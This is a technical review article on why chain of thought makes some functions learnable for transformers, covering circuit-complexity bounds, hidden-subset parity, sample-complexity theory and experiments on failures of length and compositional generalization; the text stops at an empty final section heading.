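# Length and compositional generalization failures that persist despite chain-of-thought

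## What written steps make learnable, and what they leave open

In chain of thought, a language model writes intermediate steps before it gives an answer. A model that does badly at multiplying two large numbers directly will often get them right if it first writes down the partial products. Researchers have shown, by proof and by experiment, that training on such steps lets a network learn functions that it could not otherwise learn in a reasonable time. But the learned procedure often fails when a problem is longer than those in training (a failure of length generalization) or combines familiar steps in an unfamiliar way (a failure of compositional generalization).

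### How a transformer computes and learns

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words or single characters) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes a weighted average of the vectors at other positions into the vector at each position, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. Averaging ignores order, so the model needs a positional encoding, a signal that marks each token's position. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token. One run through the layers, called a forward pass, produces one token. To write a longer text, the model appends the new token to its input and runs again with the same weights.

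The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer does. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them by gradient descent. A loss function measures how far the model's predictions are from the correct tokens on a set of examples, and the gradient is a list of how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. The method is local because each step depends only on how small changes to the current weights would affect the loss.

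A user can ask a model for a chain of thought, or a developer can train the model on written steps. When the steps follow a fixed format, researchers call them a scratchpad.

Expressibility, learnability and extrapolation are easy to confuse. A function is expressible if some setting of the model's weights computes it, even if training never finds that setting. It is learnable if training finds such weights with a feasible amount of data and computation, judged on problems like those in training. A learned procedure extrapolates if it stays correct on longer problems or new combinations. A function can be expressible without being learnable, and a learned procedure can fail to extrapolate. The theory of chain of thought has strong results on expressibility and learnability, but only a few on extrapolation.

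### What one forward pass can compute

The standard bound on a single forward pass comes from circuit complexity, which studies functions through the circuits of simple logic gates that compute them. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) defines a circuit's depth as the length of the longest path from an input bit to the output, which is the number of operations that must happen one after another. TC0 is the class of functions computable by circuits whose depth stays constant and whose number of gates grows only polynomially as the input gets longer. These circuits may use majority gates, which take any number of inputs and output 1 if more than half of them are 1.

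A transformer fits this description because its number of layers does not grow with its input. Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves the bound layer by layer. The proof assumes that each number inside the network has about $\log n$ bits of precision on an input of $n$ tokens, roughly enough to write down a position. Each layer then becomes a constant-depth circuit, and a fixed number of stacked layers still has constant depth. The circuits need majority gates for attention, because an average over all $n$ positions, held to $\log n$ bits, is accurate enough to count, which is what a majority gate does (*Ceiling of a Task*, 2026). With a constant number of bits, the network cannot count this way, and one forward pass falls into the smaller class AC0, which has no majority gates. Raising the precision above $\log n$ bits does not help much, since *Transformers in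 Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extends the TC0 bound to precision far beyond anything practical.

The bound matters for tasks that seem to need many operations in strict sequence, such as tracking the positions of five objects in a row through a long list of swaps. Complexity theorists widely conjecture that this kind of state tracking lies outside TC0, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth and log precision can do it in one forward pass at every length. A chain of thought removes this obstacle because a model that writes $T$ tokens performs $T$ forward passes in series, each taking the earlier tokens as input.

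TC0 is an upper bound, so showing that a function such as parity is in TC0 does not prove that a transformer can compute it, let alone that it will learn to do so in training.

### Parity over a hidden subset

The parity of a bit string is 1 if the string has an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. A TC0 circuit can compute it by counting the ones. In the version that learning theorists use, the label is the parity of only some of the bits, and the learner does not know which. Suppose the input has eight bits and the hidden subset consists of positions 2, 3, 5 and 8. For the input 01100101, the bits in those positions are 1, 1, 0 and 1, so the label is 1. The learner sees many random inputs with their labels and must predict the label of a new one.

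Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained a small network on this problem, with the subset drawn at random from all subsets of $d$ bits. The network had one hidden layer of $10d$ units, more than enough to express any of these parities. Accuracy still fell as $d$ grew, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing.

A nearly correct guess at the subset predicts the parity no better than chance. For example, positions 2, 3 and 5 omit only the last member of the true subset, position 8. The two parities agree exactly when bit 8 is 0, which happens half the time on random inputs. Any other wrong subset also gives the right parity half the time. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) state in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that parities over different subsets are uncorrelated, so the learner can't tell from accuracy which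 of its guessed positions are right until all of them are.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turn this into a bound on the gradient. Let $H$ be the collection of possible target functions, $p_w$ the network's output at weights $w$, and $G(w)^2$ a bound on the average squared size of that output's derivative. If any two members of $H$ are uncorrelated, then the variance of the gradient across targets satisfies

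$$\mathrm{Var} \le \frac{G(w)^2}{|H|}.$$

For the squared loss, this follows from the form of the gradient, $\mathbb{E}[p_w \nabla p_w] - \mathbb{E}[h \nabla p_w]$, where $h$ is the target. Only the second term depends on the target, through the correlation of $h$ with the derivative of the output. A function's squared correlations with mutually uncorrelated functions add up to at most its own mean square, so it cannot correlate strongly with many of them. Averaged over the $|H|$ candidate targets, the squared correlation is therefore at most $G(w)^2/|H|$.

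There are $2^d$ parities on $d$ bits, so at 30 bits the variance is below a billionth of $G(w)^2$. A gradient estimated from a batch also has sampling noise, and reducing that noise to the size of the signal would take on the order of a billion examples. In practice the gradient looks the same whichever subset is the target, so training ends at parameters unrelated to the target. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) explains this consequence and extends it to functions that are only almost independent of one another. A deeper or wider network does not help, because the bound holds for any differentiable model with gradients of reasonable size.

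Not every parity function is this hard to learn. The difficulty lies in not knowing which subset of bits matters, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all the bits. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022) shows that fully connected networks trained with noisy gradient descent can do appreciably better than a constant guess only if the target correlates with the parity of a very small subset of the bits, or of a subset that leaves out very few. Parity over all $d$ bits meets this condition, but parity over half of them does not. Barak and colleagues trained many architectures, including transformers, on parities of up to 4 bits out of 30. The networks succeeded after a number of steps that grew roughly as $n^{O(k)}$ for $k$ relevant bits out of $n$, which is feasible for three or four bits but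 not for half of a long string.

The data contain enough information to identify the hidden subset, since Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving linear equations, recovers it from about $d$ examples. Abbe and Sandon's *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that gradient descent can also learn parities in polynomial time, given small batches and a carefully constructed starting point. Abbe and Boix-Adserà describe that construction as a network with memory and computation modules that can emulate any learning algorithm, which is very different from how transformers are initialized in practice. The hardness result is therefore not an absolute impossibility, but it is good evidence about ordinary networks trained in the ordinary way on inputs and final labels.

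### The same task with its steps written out

When the training data includes the intermediate steps, the model learns to write the running parity after each of the relevant bits, which are 1101 in this example.

| Step | Parity so far | Next relevant bit | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (none) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The chain is 1, 0, 0, 1, and its last token is the answer. Each token depends on at most two bits, the previous token and one new input bit. If the hidden subset had 400 members, the chain would have 400 tokens, and each would still depend on at most two bits.

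This changes the information in the gradient. To get step 3 right, the network has to find one of about $d^2/2$ pairs of positions, rather than one of $2^d$ subsets. Each step has its own term in the loss, so finding the right pair for step 3 lowers the loss even if every other step is still wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already seen the benefit of such intermediate feedback outside language. They trained networks to tell whether an odd or even number of pictures in a set showed a line sloping downwards. As the sets grew, networks trained on the final answer alone fell further behind those that also received the slope of each line. With large enough sets, they made no progress in 20,000 iterations, while the other networks were trained for only 2,500.

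Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) gave the first proof that written steps make an unlearnable task learnable, in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*. They took parity over a hidden half of $d$ bits and arranged the steps as a tree that computes the parities of adjacent pairs, then the parities of those results, and so on. For 1101, the pairs 11 and 01 give 0 and 1, which together give 1. With the steps in the training data, the number of examples and of gradient updates grows only polynomially in $d$. Without them, the number of updates must grow exponentially for gradient descent on the full data distribution. Training uses teacher forcing, so the network reads the correct earlier steps during training and its own earlier steps only at test time. This switch adds little error at a fixed length, because the chance of a wrong answer is at most the sum of the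 chances of error at the individual steps.

Their theorem covers an Elman network, a simple recurrent design from 1990, so they tested transformers by experiment. They trained models the size of BERT-base, a widely used language model from 2018, on inputs of 8 to 256 bits. On 32 bits, a model without written steps had learned nothing after more than 2 million training iterations, while a model with written steps learned the task easily.

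Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved the missing theorem for a very simplified transformer, with a single layer whose attention depends only on position. With teacher forcing and slightly more than $d^2$ examples, a single gradient update is enough to learn parity. Their proof follows the counting argument above. For each written step, the correct pair of earlier positions contributes a term at full strength, because the product of the three bits involved is the same in every example, while the terms for wrong pairs mostly cancel out. The update therefore raises the attention weights at the right positions and barely changes the others. In their experiments on 64-bit inputs with 32 relevant bits, the model trained on answers alone stayed at chance, while the model with teacher forcing solved the task. A third model had the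 correct steps in its loss but had to build on its own outputs during training. It got many steps right, but its final answers never improved. Adding a filter that blocked uninformative intermediate results fixed this.

Their lower bound proves only a polynomial gap between training with and without steps when the number of examples is polynomial, which is the realistic case. The exponential gap needs exponentially many examples.

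Wies and colleagues extend the result from parity to any function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. Such a function has a circuit of polynomial size, and a chain can list the value of every gate. Each gate depends on only a few earlier values, so the same proof applies and the function becomes learnable. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions cannot be learned by any polynomial-time learner that sees only inputs and answers.

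The theorems imply that written steps make everything computable learnable, provided someone can supply the correct steps. Whoever writes the running parities for the training data must already know the hidden subset, and whoever writes out a circuit's gates must already have the circuit. This is true even when Kim and Suzuki drop teacher forcing, because the loss still contains the correct intermediate values. The hard search therefore shifts from the learner to whoever prepares the demonstrations. Wies and colleagues leave open how much of the supervision one could remove before the advantage disappears.

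### How many demonstrations a long chain needs

Beyond parity, a more general line of theory studies how the amount of training data needed depends on the length of the chain, for any rule that writes one token at a time. It uses the framework of *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025). An unknown rule maps a string to its next token. Applying the rule $T$ times, and appending each new token to the string, produces a chain whose final token is the answer. The learner is given a class of candidate rules that contains the true one. It trains on either whole chains or only prompts and answers, and in both cases it is tested on its final answer to a new prompt.

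Joshi and colleagues measure the size of the class by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which rules in the class can attach every possible pattern of yes/no labels. A class with a larger VC dimension can fit more patterns and needs more data to pin down. They prove that when the learner sees only answers, the number of examples needed is at most proportional to $T$ times the VC dimension. They also construct classes for which this bound can't be improved much, because any learner with fewer than half of $T$ times the VC dimension in examples is likely to get at least a quarter of its answers wrong. When the learner sees the steps, the factor $T$ in the bound shrinks to $\log T$. Going from chains of 10 steps to chains of 1,000 multiplies this bound by 3, while the answer-only bound grows a hundredfold.

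The saving comes from using the same rule at every step. A demonstration of $T$ steps gives $T$ examples of that rule, so longer chains provide more data. If each step had its own rule, as in Malach's 2023 analysis, the number of demonstrations required would grow linearly with $T$ even if the steps were shown. Given a computationally efficient way to find a next-token rule that fits a set of examples, one can also learn efficiently from whole chains, but no such guarantee exists for learning from answers alone.

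*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) removes the logarithm by showing that, for every class of finite VC dimension with two possible tokens, the number of demonstrations needed under step supervision does not depend on $T$. It also shows that under answer-only training, almost any rate of growth between constant and linear occurs for some class, so the linear figure of Joshi and colleagues is a worst case.

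The 2026 result has a constant that can be exponentially large in the VC dimension. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) reduces this constant to the best possible value for two tokens. Its method trains several rules on random resamples of the data and lets them vote on each token. The vote matters because a single rule that fits all the demonstrations can still need the extra factor of $\log T$ in the worst case, and ordinary training of one network produces a single rule.

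These bounds on the number of demonstrations are independent of $T$, but they all fix $T$ in advance and draw the test prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts. Hanneke and colleagues show that learning 1,000-step chains from 1,000-step demonstrations takes no more demonstrations than learning 10-step chains from 10-step demonstrations, up to a constant that depends on the class. Their result does not cover training on 10-step chains and testing on 1,000-step chains.

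Learnability results this general cannot show that a network will generalize to longer chains, because the training data fit more than one rule. For example, a rule could write the correct running parity for the first 100 steps and then copy the previous token. Every demonstration of up to 100 steps fits both this rule and true parity. Which one a network learns depends on the architecture, the format of the steps and the biases of gradient descent, and the VC dimension does not predict it. Kim and Suzuki's construction is limited more directly, because its learned matrix has one row and one column for each position in the input and the chain. When trained on 64 bits, 32 of them relevant, the matrix is 95 by 95 and has no weight for a 65th input bit.

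### Longer problems and new combinations

Length generalization means correct performance on inputs or chains longer than any in training. A network that has learned running parity on strings of up to four bits, such as 1101, generalizes in length if it also computes parity correctly on longer strings such as 11010110. In this task the chain grows with the input, but a chain can also grow while the input stays about the same length. "Start from 3, double it and keep the last digit, 50 times over" is about as long as the same question with 5 repetitions, but its chain is ten times as long. Separating the two kinds of length helps diagnose failures, because a longer input makes it harder to find the right token to read, while a longer chain has more steps where an error can occur. For parity, only some chain formats generalize to longer strings.

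Compositional generalization means correct performance on new combinations of steps that each appeared in training. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A model trained only on products of two single digits, multiplication by ten and addition has to compute 7 · 26. This type of problem is new to the model, but it can write out the solution using only the kinds of steps it trained on: 7 · 2 = 14, 10 · 14 = 140, 7 · 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182.

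Chain of thought can convert one unfamiliar question into several familiar ones, which is the best theoretical reason to hope that it carries a model beyond its training data. In Zhang and colleagues' formalism, as long as the chain stays on the correct path, the error on its final question is small whenever questions of that sort resemble the training questions. However, their formalism uses a fixed rule to decide which question comes next, while a language model has to produce the decomposition as well as the answers. The three kinds of practice problem don't teach it to split 26 into 20 and 6. The example also mixes composition with length, since the training problems take one step and 7 · 26 takes four. A cleaner test holds the number of steps constant by training on "double, then add 3" and "add 3, then reverse the digits", and testing on "double, then reverse the digits".

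Some researchers argue that a trained model is unlikely to have a given dangerous behaviour because gradient descent could not have learned the computation behind it. The parity result is the kind of evidence this argument relies on. Written steps can make such a computation learnable for chains like those in training, so the argument then holds only if the behaviour depends on longer chains or newer combinations and models fail at them.

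## Controlled experiments on longer inputs and new combinations

Outsiders rarely know exactly what a commercial language model was trained on, so they can't be sure that a given problem is new to it. Some researchers therefore write the training data themselves. They know the length of the longest training problem and which combinations of steps never occurred, so they can test a model just outside those limits. These experiments are less realistic, because most use small models, or larger ones fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow set of examples) for a single artificial task.

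### Parity and short programs

Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) carried out an early systematic study, *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, using LaMDA, a family of Google models trained on ordinary text. They fine-tuned the models on two tasks. The first was to find the parity of all the bits in a string. The second was to give the final value of the last variable in a short Python program where each line sets a variable to true or false. Both tasks can be solved at any length by simply going through the bits or lines in order and keeping track of the current value.

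The first models answered without writing out steps. On parity, training covered strings of 10 to 21 bits and the tests covered 3 to 40. On the programs, training covered 3 to 8 operations and the tests went up to 19. Accuracy was near perfect at the training lengths and fell quickly beyond them. Model size made little difference across a range of 244 million to 64 billion parameters (weights).

Anil and colleagues also trained models on programs with shuffled lines, so the models could not learn to execute the lines in order. On long programs, these models did about as well as models trained on intact programs. At those lengths, training on intact programs therefore helped little more than learning surface cues, such as which operations appear.

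A second parity experiment used only 30-bit strings and varied the number of ones, from 10 to 20 in training and from 1 to 30 in the tests. Accuracy was 100% inside the training range and no better than guessing outside it. Unfamiliar positions can't explain the failure, because all 30 positions had occurred in training. Anil and colleagues infer that the model counts the ones and maps the count to an answer. A model can learn in this way that 14 is even and 15 is odd without learning whether 23 is even or odd. Attention is well suited to counting, whereas keeping a running parity requires a sequence of operations.

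The experiments with programs gave a similar result. A model trained on programs of up to 16 lines did well on programs of up to 32 lines, provided that the longest chain of dependent variables was no longer than in training. The number of lines mattered much less than the length of this chain. Performance at familiar lengths did not predict performance at longer ones. Parity runs with the same data and architecture, and roughly the same loss on familiar lengths, performed very differently on longer strings, depending on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far gradient descent moves the weights at each step.

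### Scratchpads and worked examples

Anil and colleagues then trained models to write out the running parity, so the scratchpad for 11011011 is 10010010. This kind of supervision makes parity over a hidden subset learnable at a fixed length, but it did not make the models generalize to longer strings.

The researchers first suspected that the failures came from positional encoding and from stopping too early. A longer string puts the next bit at a distance from the current step that never occurred in training, and a model trained only on short chains may end its output too soon. They padded the inputs and scratchpads with dummy tokens to keep the total number of tokens constant and the next relevant bit at a familiar distance. Padding helped, but large failures remained. On strings longer than those in training, the models often got even the first few steps wrong, although they performed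 the same steps correctly on shorter strings.

The next experiment hid tokens that the current step did not need. One version masked the irrelevant input bits, another masked the earlier scratchpad tokens, and a third masked both, which produced perfect length generalization. The irrelevant input bits did more harm than the earlier scratchpad tokens. The models had therefore learned to combine a bit with the previous parity at any length, but not to reliably find the right bit in a longer string. Because masking picks out the right bit for the model, the result does not mean that the model had learned the whole procedure.

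In-context learning gave a very different result when Anil and colleagues tested a 128-billion-parameter LaMDA model without fine-tuning. They rephrased parity as a story about people who do or don't flip a coin, and the prompt contained a few worked examples with three or four flips. The model used the same solution layout for questions with up to 20 flips, and its accuracy stayed well above chance. Fine-tuning with worked examples in the prompt improved accuracy further, and the error rate per step then stayed roughly constant along the chain.

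This success did not carry over to the programs, which the pretrained model handled badly. For the programs, fine-tuning with worked examples generalized no better than fine-tuning without them. When the researchers replaced the coin story with an artificial notation that the pretrained model also handled badly, the fine-tuned model again failed on long parity problems. They hypothesize that fine-tuning can strengthen a skill that already extrapolates but does not create one.

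Unlike the bit strings, the coin story numbers each flip, and the worked solution repeats that number at the corresponding step. The experiment does not isolate the effect of this difference. Matching numbers makes it easy to find the right flip, and the scratchpad models failed because they could not find the right position. Later experiments with signposts (unique markers attached to each position) directly test whether such matching explains the improvement.

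### New pairs from two operations

Every step in parity is the same, so testing new combinations requires a task with several kinds of step. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses two operations on four-letter strings. F1 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so HUSP becomes UHFC. F2 moves the first letter to the end, so UHFC becomes HFCU. Each question gives a string and two operations, and the model writes the result of the first operation before giving the answer.

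Small transformers trained from scratch on three of the four possible pairs got every chain correct on those pairs. On the fourth, F2 followed by F2, they got 0.01% of chains correct. They always produced the correct intermediate string for this pair but almost never the correct answer.

In one of their failed chains, a model trained only on F1 followed by F2 was asked to apply F1 twice to HUSP. It got the first step right, writing UHFC. It then wrote F2 where the question had F1, applied F2 correctly, and answered HFCU. The right answer was HUSP, since two shifts of 13 places return every letter to the original.

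Little in the training data favored any other behavior. If the missing pair is F2 followed by F2, every training question that starts with F2 continues with F1. The rule "after F2, do F1" then fits the training data as well as the rule "do the next operation in the question". With two operations, leaving out any one of the four pairs creates such a shortcut. The result is therefore weak evidence that transformers can't recombine steps, though it is a real failure of compositional generalization.

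Zhao and colleagues trained a model on F1 followed by F2 and tested it on F2 followed by F1. Every answer was correct, but every chain was wrong. These two operations give the same result in either order, so the model could apply them in the trained order and still produce the right string. The researchers then added a third operation, for which order does matter, though each model still trained on only two different operations. Models trained on one order got nothing right in the other. When they held out a repeated operation instead, fewer than 10% of chains were correct.

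### New maps

Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, used many more building blocks and got better results. The task was to find the shortest route between two places on a grid with some roads blocked. They first trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 10 million random walks over all the maps, which taught it which places are neighbours. They then fine-tuned it on shortest routes of up to 20 moves in a single map with 2,000 places. Given the start and end, the model writes the route as a series of compass directions.

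The tests used maps on which the model had never trained on a shortest route. For routes within the training length, it found a shortest one more than 90% of the time. The model had seen the places on these maps in random walks, but random walks don't show how to get somewhere efficiently, and after pretraining alone it found no shortest routes. It must have learned a rule on one map and applied it to places where it had never used that rule.

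The rule transferred better when the questions covered more of the training map. Tong, Ye and colleagues separately varied the share of places that appeared in the training questions and the number of destinations paired with each starting point, keeping the total number of examples roughly fixed. With 4% of the places covered, increasing the number of destinations raised success on new maps from 0.08 to only 0.29, so more combinations of the same few places could not make up for the missing ones. With 32% covered, it raised success from 0.47 to 0.91.

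They found a similar pattern in mathematics. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general language model, on about 1,000 physics word problems with chains of thought written by a stronger model. Accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.77 when the problems covered as many different sets of arithmetic operations as possible, to 0.74 with fewer sets and more problems per set, and to 0.70 with fewer problems and ten solutions to each. The test problems came from the same category as the training problems, so this experiment is weaker evidence about new combinations than the maps. However, it involves written reasoning, whereas the route model writes its moves without reasoning first, although each move depends on the earlier ones, as the steps in a chain of thought do.

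Training a model to apply a rule at hundreds of places provides much more evidence that the places are interchangeable than training it on two operations provides that the operations are. The two studies differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison. Still, the experiment on coverage suggests that the near-zero scores reported by Zhao and colleagues are partly due to the limited variety in their models' training data.

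### Longer routes

On routes longer than those in training, the same route-finding model did much worse, and about equally so on the training map and on new maps. Tong, Ye and colleagues asked whether long routes fail only because they contain more places to go wrong. They split each long route into two parts, each short enough to fall within the training range, and gave the model the parts as separate questions. By the rules of probability,

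$$P(\text{whole}) = P(\text{whole} \mid \text{both parts})\,P(\text{both parts}) + P(\text{whole, but not both parts}).$$

| | 21 to 30 moves | 31 to 40 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Whole route correct | 0.774 | 0.530 |
| Both parts correct | 0.846 | 0.796 |
| Whole route correct, given that both parts are | 0.811 | 0.589 |
| Whole route correct, but not both parts | 0.082 | 0.061 |

The parts became only slightly harder. The main change is in the third row, where the model can produce both parts of the route but fails to produce the whole. If the third-row figure had stayed at 0.811, success on the longer routes would have been about 0.71 instead of 0.53.

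Tong, Ye and colleagues call this recursive instability. Another of their results suggests a possible cause. They trained a small network to read the remaining distance to the destination from the model's internal vectors. It picked the correct one of ten distance bands, which covered up to 20 moves, up to 86% of the time. If the model uses this signal to choose its moves, it may fail on a 35-move route because the route starts at a distance that never occurred in the shortest-route training. The researchers measured only up to 20 moves, so whether the signal becomes unreliable beyond that is unknown.

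### Strings and chains of a single length

Zhao and colleagues also tested length. Models trained only on four-letter strings got no chains right on strings of two, three, five or six letters. Given the five letters IGLLQ, one model answered with the four letters TYYV instead of TYYDV. They found much the same for the number of steps when they fine-tuned two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct, on questions with exactly two operations. Both models got every two-operation question right and every one-operation question wrong. On three operations, they scored 0% and 0.26%.

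Neither difficulty nor accumulated error can explain the score of zero on shorter problems, because one operation is easier than two and leaves less room for errors to accumulate. The models had learned to write a chain of a fixed length, which fitted the data perfectly because every training example had the same length. When asked for a single operation, one model added extra letters until the chain was as long as a two-step chain. Models trained instead on text cut into segments of varying length did better on new lengths.

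Other experiments with a range of training sizes find that models generalize worse from small inputs to large ones than from large to small. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports results on grid puzzles for three families of small models. When models trained on small grids were tested on large ones, scores fell by 40 to 59 percentage points. When models trained on large grids were tested on small ones, scores fell by 14 and 6 points for two of the families and rose by 11 for the third.

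Zhao and colleagues support their account of these failures with a theorem. Let $\Delta$ be the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no examples in common. If the loss on any example lies between 0 and $B$, the expected test loss is at most the training loss plus $2B\Delta$, plus a term that shrinks as the number of examples grows. The loss can never exceed $B$, so the bound is uninformative once $\Delta$ reaches one half. When all test examples have lengths that never occurred in training, $\Delta$ is 1. The theorem is then compatible with both complete failure and perfect generalization, so only the experiments can support the claim of brittleness.

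### When written proofs make things worse

The comparisons so far don't show whether written steps help with length at all. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, tested this by training the same models with and without them. They fine-tuned pretrained models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families to decide whether statements in propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "implies") are true. Some models learned to write a formal proof before the verdict, and the others gave the verdict immediately. In each collection of statements, training covered proofs up to the median length and the tests used longer ones.

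The collections differ in breadth, which is the number of distinct statements of a given size, and in depth, which is the number of steps in a proof. Two are broad and fairly shallow. One contains unrestricted statements, and the other contains statements that use only "implies". On both, the models that wrote proofs usually generalized better, particularly the larger ones.

The result was reversed on the two narrow collections. The deeper one is based on the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. The principle is obvious, but a proof in propositional logic can grow exponentially with the number of pigeons. Here the models that answered immediately did better, by up to 50 percentage points at 7 billion parameters.

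The models that wrote proofs generally gave fewer wrong verdicts, but on deep problems they often failed to reach a verdict at all. Much of their disadvantage may therefore come from proofs that never end rather than from wrong verdicts. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a model can also be right without producing anything resembling a proof. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan acknowledge that the comparison might come out differently on tasks with more possible answers. They also checked the written proofs and found that a correct verdict did not always come with a valid proof.

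To see whether the reversal was specific to logic, they built a simpler task. It has $B$ separate chains of $D$ symbols each, and the question is whether one symbol leads to another. They trained a single-layer transformer on pairs up to a certain distance apart and tested it on pairs further apart. One version answered directly, while the other listed all the symbols in the relevant chain before answering.

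As the number of chains $B$ grew, the accuracy of direct answers on the longer distances fell roughly in proportion to $1/B^2$, while accuracy with a scratchpad did not change. Direct answers scaled better with depth, however. The greatest depth at which a model could still fit its training data grew in proportion to its width $H$ (the length of its vectors) for direct answers, but only to $\sqrt{H}$ with the scratchpad. To handle chains twice as long, the direct model therefore needs twice the width and the scratchpad model four times. They attribute this to attention over a long list, where the few tokens that determine the answer make up a shrinking share of the average. They do not claim that the same mechanism explains the failures of the large models, where endless proofs are the more visible problem.

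### Other explanations for the failures

A low score on longer problems does not prove that a model lacks the algorithm. The model may have learned it but fail on unfamiliar positions or an odd format, it may stop at the wrong point, or it may be too small. The studies control for these possibilities to different degrees.

| Study | Position signals | Stopping point | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|
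| Anil and colleagues | Padding keeps distances familiar; one test fixes strings at 30 bits | Padding keeps the number of tokens constant | 244 million to 64 billion parameters |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two ways of padding or regrouping the training text | No separate test | 62,000 to 3 billion from scratch; 8 and 14 billion fine-tuned |
| Tong, Ye and colleagues | Pretraining on walks much longer than any training route | Separate count of routes that miss the destination | One eight-layer model |
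| Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan | No positional encoding in the simpler task | Separate count of proofs that never end | Three model families, up to 32 billion |

Untrained position signals explain at most part of these failures. They do matter, since padding helped in the parity experiments, but the model failed on 30-bit strings that contained no new positions. The route-finding model had already been trained on positions far beyond 40 in its random walks. That control is slightly less strict, because the model had used the later positions only for random walks and never for finding a shortest route.

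The stopping point matters most for the long proofs, but it also affects the routes to some extent. Among the failed routes of 41 to 50 moves that Tong, Ye and colleagues examined, 49% never reached the destination, 45% reached it by a detour and 6% contained an impossible move. Within the training range, 80% of the failures were detours. Counting every valid route as a success, however long, raised the scores but did not remove the decline.

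The effect of format is harder to judge. Zhao and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in their questions. At a noise level of 5%, the share of fully correct chains fell from 100% to 32% for LLaMA3-8B and to 10% for Qwen3-14B-Instruct, and at 30% it was almost zero. But some of these changes alter the problem as well as its format. For example, deleting one of the two operations leaves a one-operation question, which models trained on two steps can't answer in any format. Noise in the parts of the question that contain neither letters nor operations had a smaller effect, so the overall figures overstate how sensitive the models are to format alone.

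After narrow fine-tuning, larger models failed in the same way as smaller ones, both in the parity experiments and in those of Zhao and colleagues. But larger models did better at writing proofs for broad collections of statements and at using worked examples in a prompt. The route-finding study used a single small architecture, so its results on length provide little evidence about the effect of model size.

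### Repairs and partial successes

Some of these failures disappear with very little extra training. Zhao and colleagues found that models quickly generalized to previously unseen combinations once these made up about 0.015% of the training data. Tong, Ye and colleagues raised success on routes of 30 moves to nearly 90% by making routes of 32 or 34 moves about 1% of the training data. Routes of 22 or 24 moves helped little, even at 12% of the data, and routes of 80 moves made performance worse.

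The extra examples bring the target inside the training range, so this is not extrapolation, and Zhao and colleagues describe such fine-tuning as a patch. But so little new data is unlikely to have taught the whole task from scratch. More plausibly, the models already had most of the procedure and needed a few examples to learn where else it applies. Anyone trying to show that a model can't do something should therefore test it both before and after a little targeted training.

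Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, found evidence of this kind without any retraining, by giving language models problems that needed more reasoning steps than those in training but used the same algorithm. The errors clustered at a few kinds of token, where certain attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention in a layer) strengthened the wrong continuation and weakened the right one. Switching off a single head often restored the correct token. Their method for finding and disabling such heads while the model is writing improved results across several tasks and models. Where this works, the network had already computed the right continuation, but a competing signal had overridden it.

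Length generalization can also transfer between tasks. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that when a model learns to handle long examples of one synthetic task, it can also handle examples of a related task that are longer than those it trained on for that task. The tasks they tested included addition and subtraction with the digits in reverse order. As transfer emerged during training, the related tasks came to rely on more of the same attention heads. Cai and colleagues have no theory that predicts when transfer will happen, and they tested only simple algorithmic tasks. Still, the result limits what one can conclude from the training range of a single task, because a model trained on many tasks may have practised the longer version of a procedure on another one.

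Reinforcement learning may also help models solve longer problems. The model generates its own solutions instead of imitating given ones, and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Tong, Ye and colleagues rewarded their model for every correct shortest route. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model worse when continued for many passes over the data, whereas reinforcement learning remained stable. However, the model trained with reinforcement learning never beat the best fine-tuned model on long routes, and the two made almost the same mistakes. Drawing ten routes and keeping the shortest raised both models' scores, but the scores still fell as the routes grew longer. With ten attempts, the reinforcement learning model only matched the fine-tuned model's score with one.

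Tong, Ye and colleagues do not claim to have refuted other researchers' reports that reinforcement learning extrapolates where fine-tuning does not. They expect reinforcement learning to help most when a good solution is hard to produce but easy to check, whereas a shortest route is nearly as easy to compute as to verify. Their model also had to start writing the route immediately, so reinforcement learning could reward a better route but could not teach the model to plan one in writing first.

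## Which algorithms extrapolate to longer inputs

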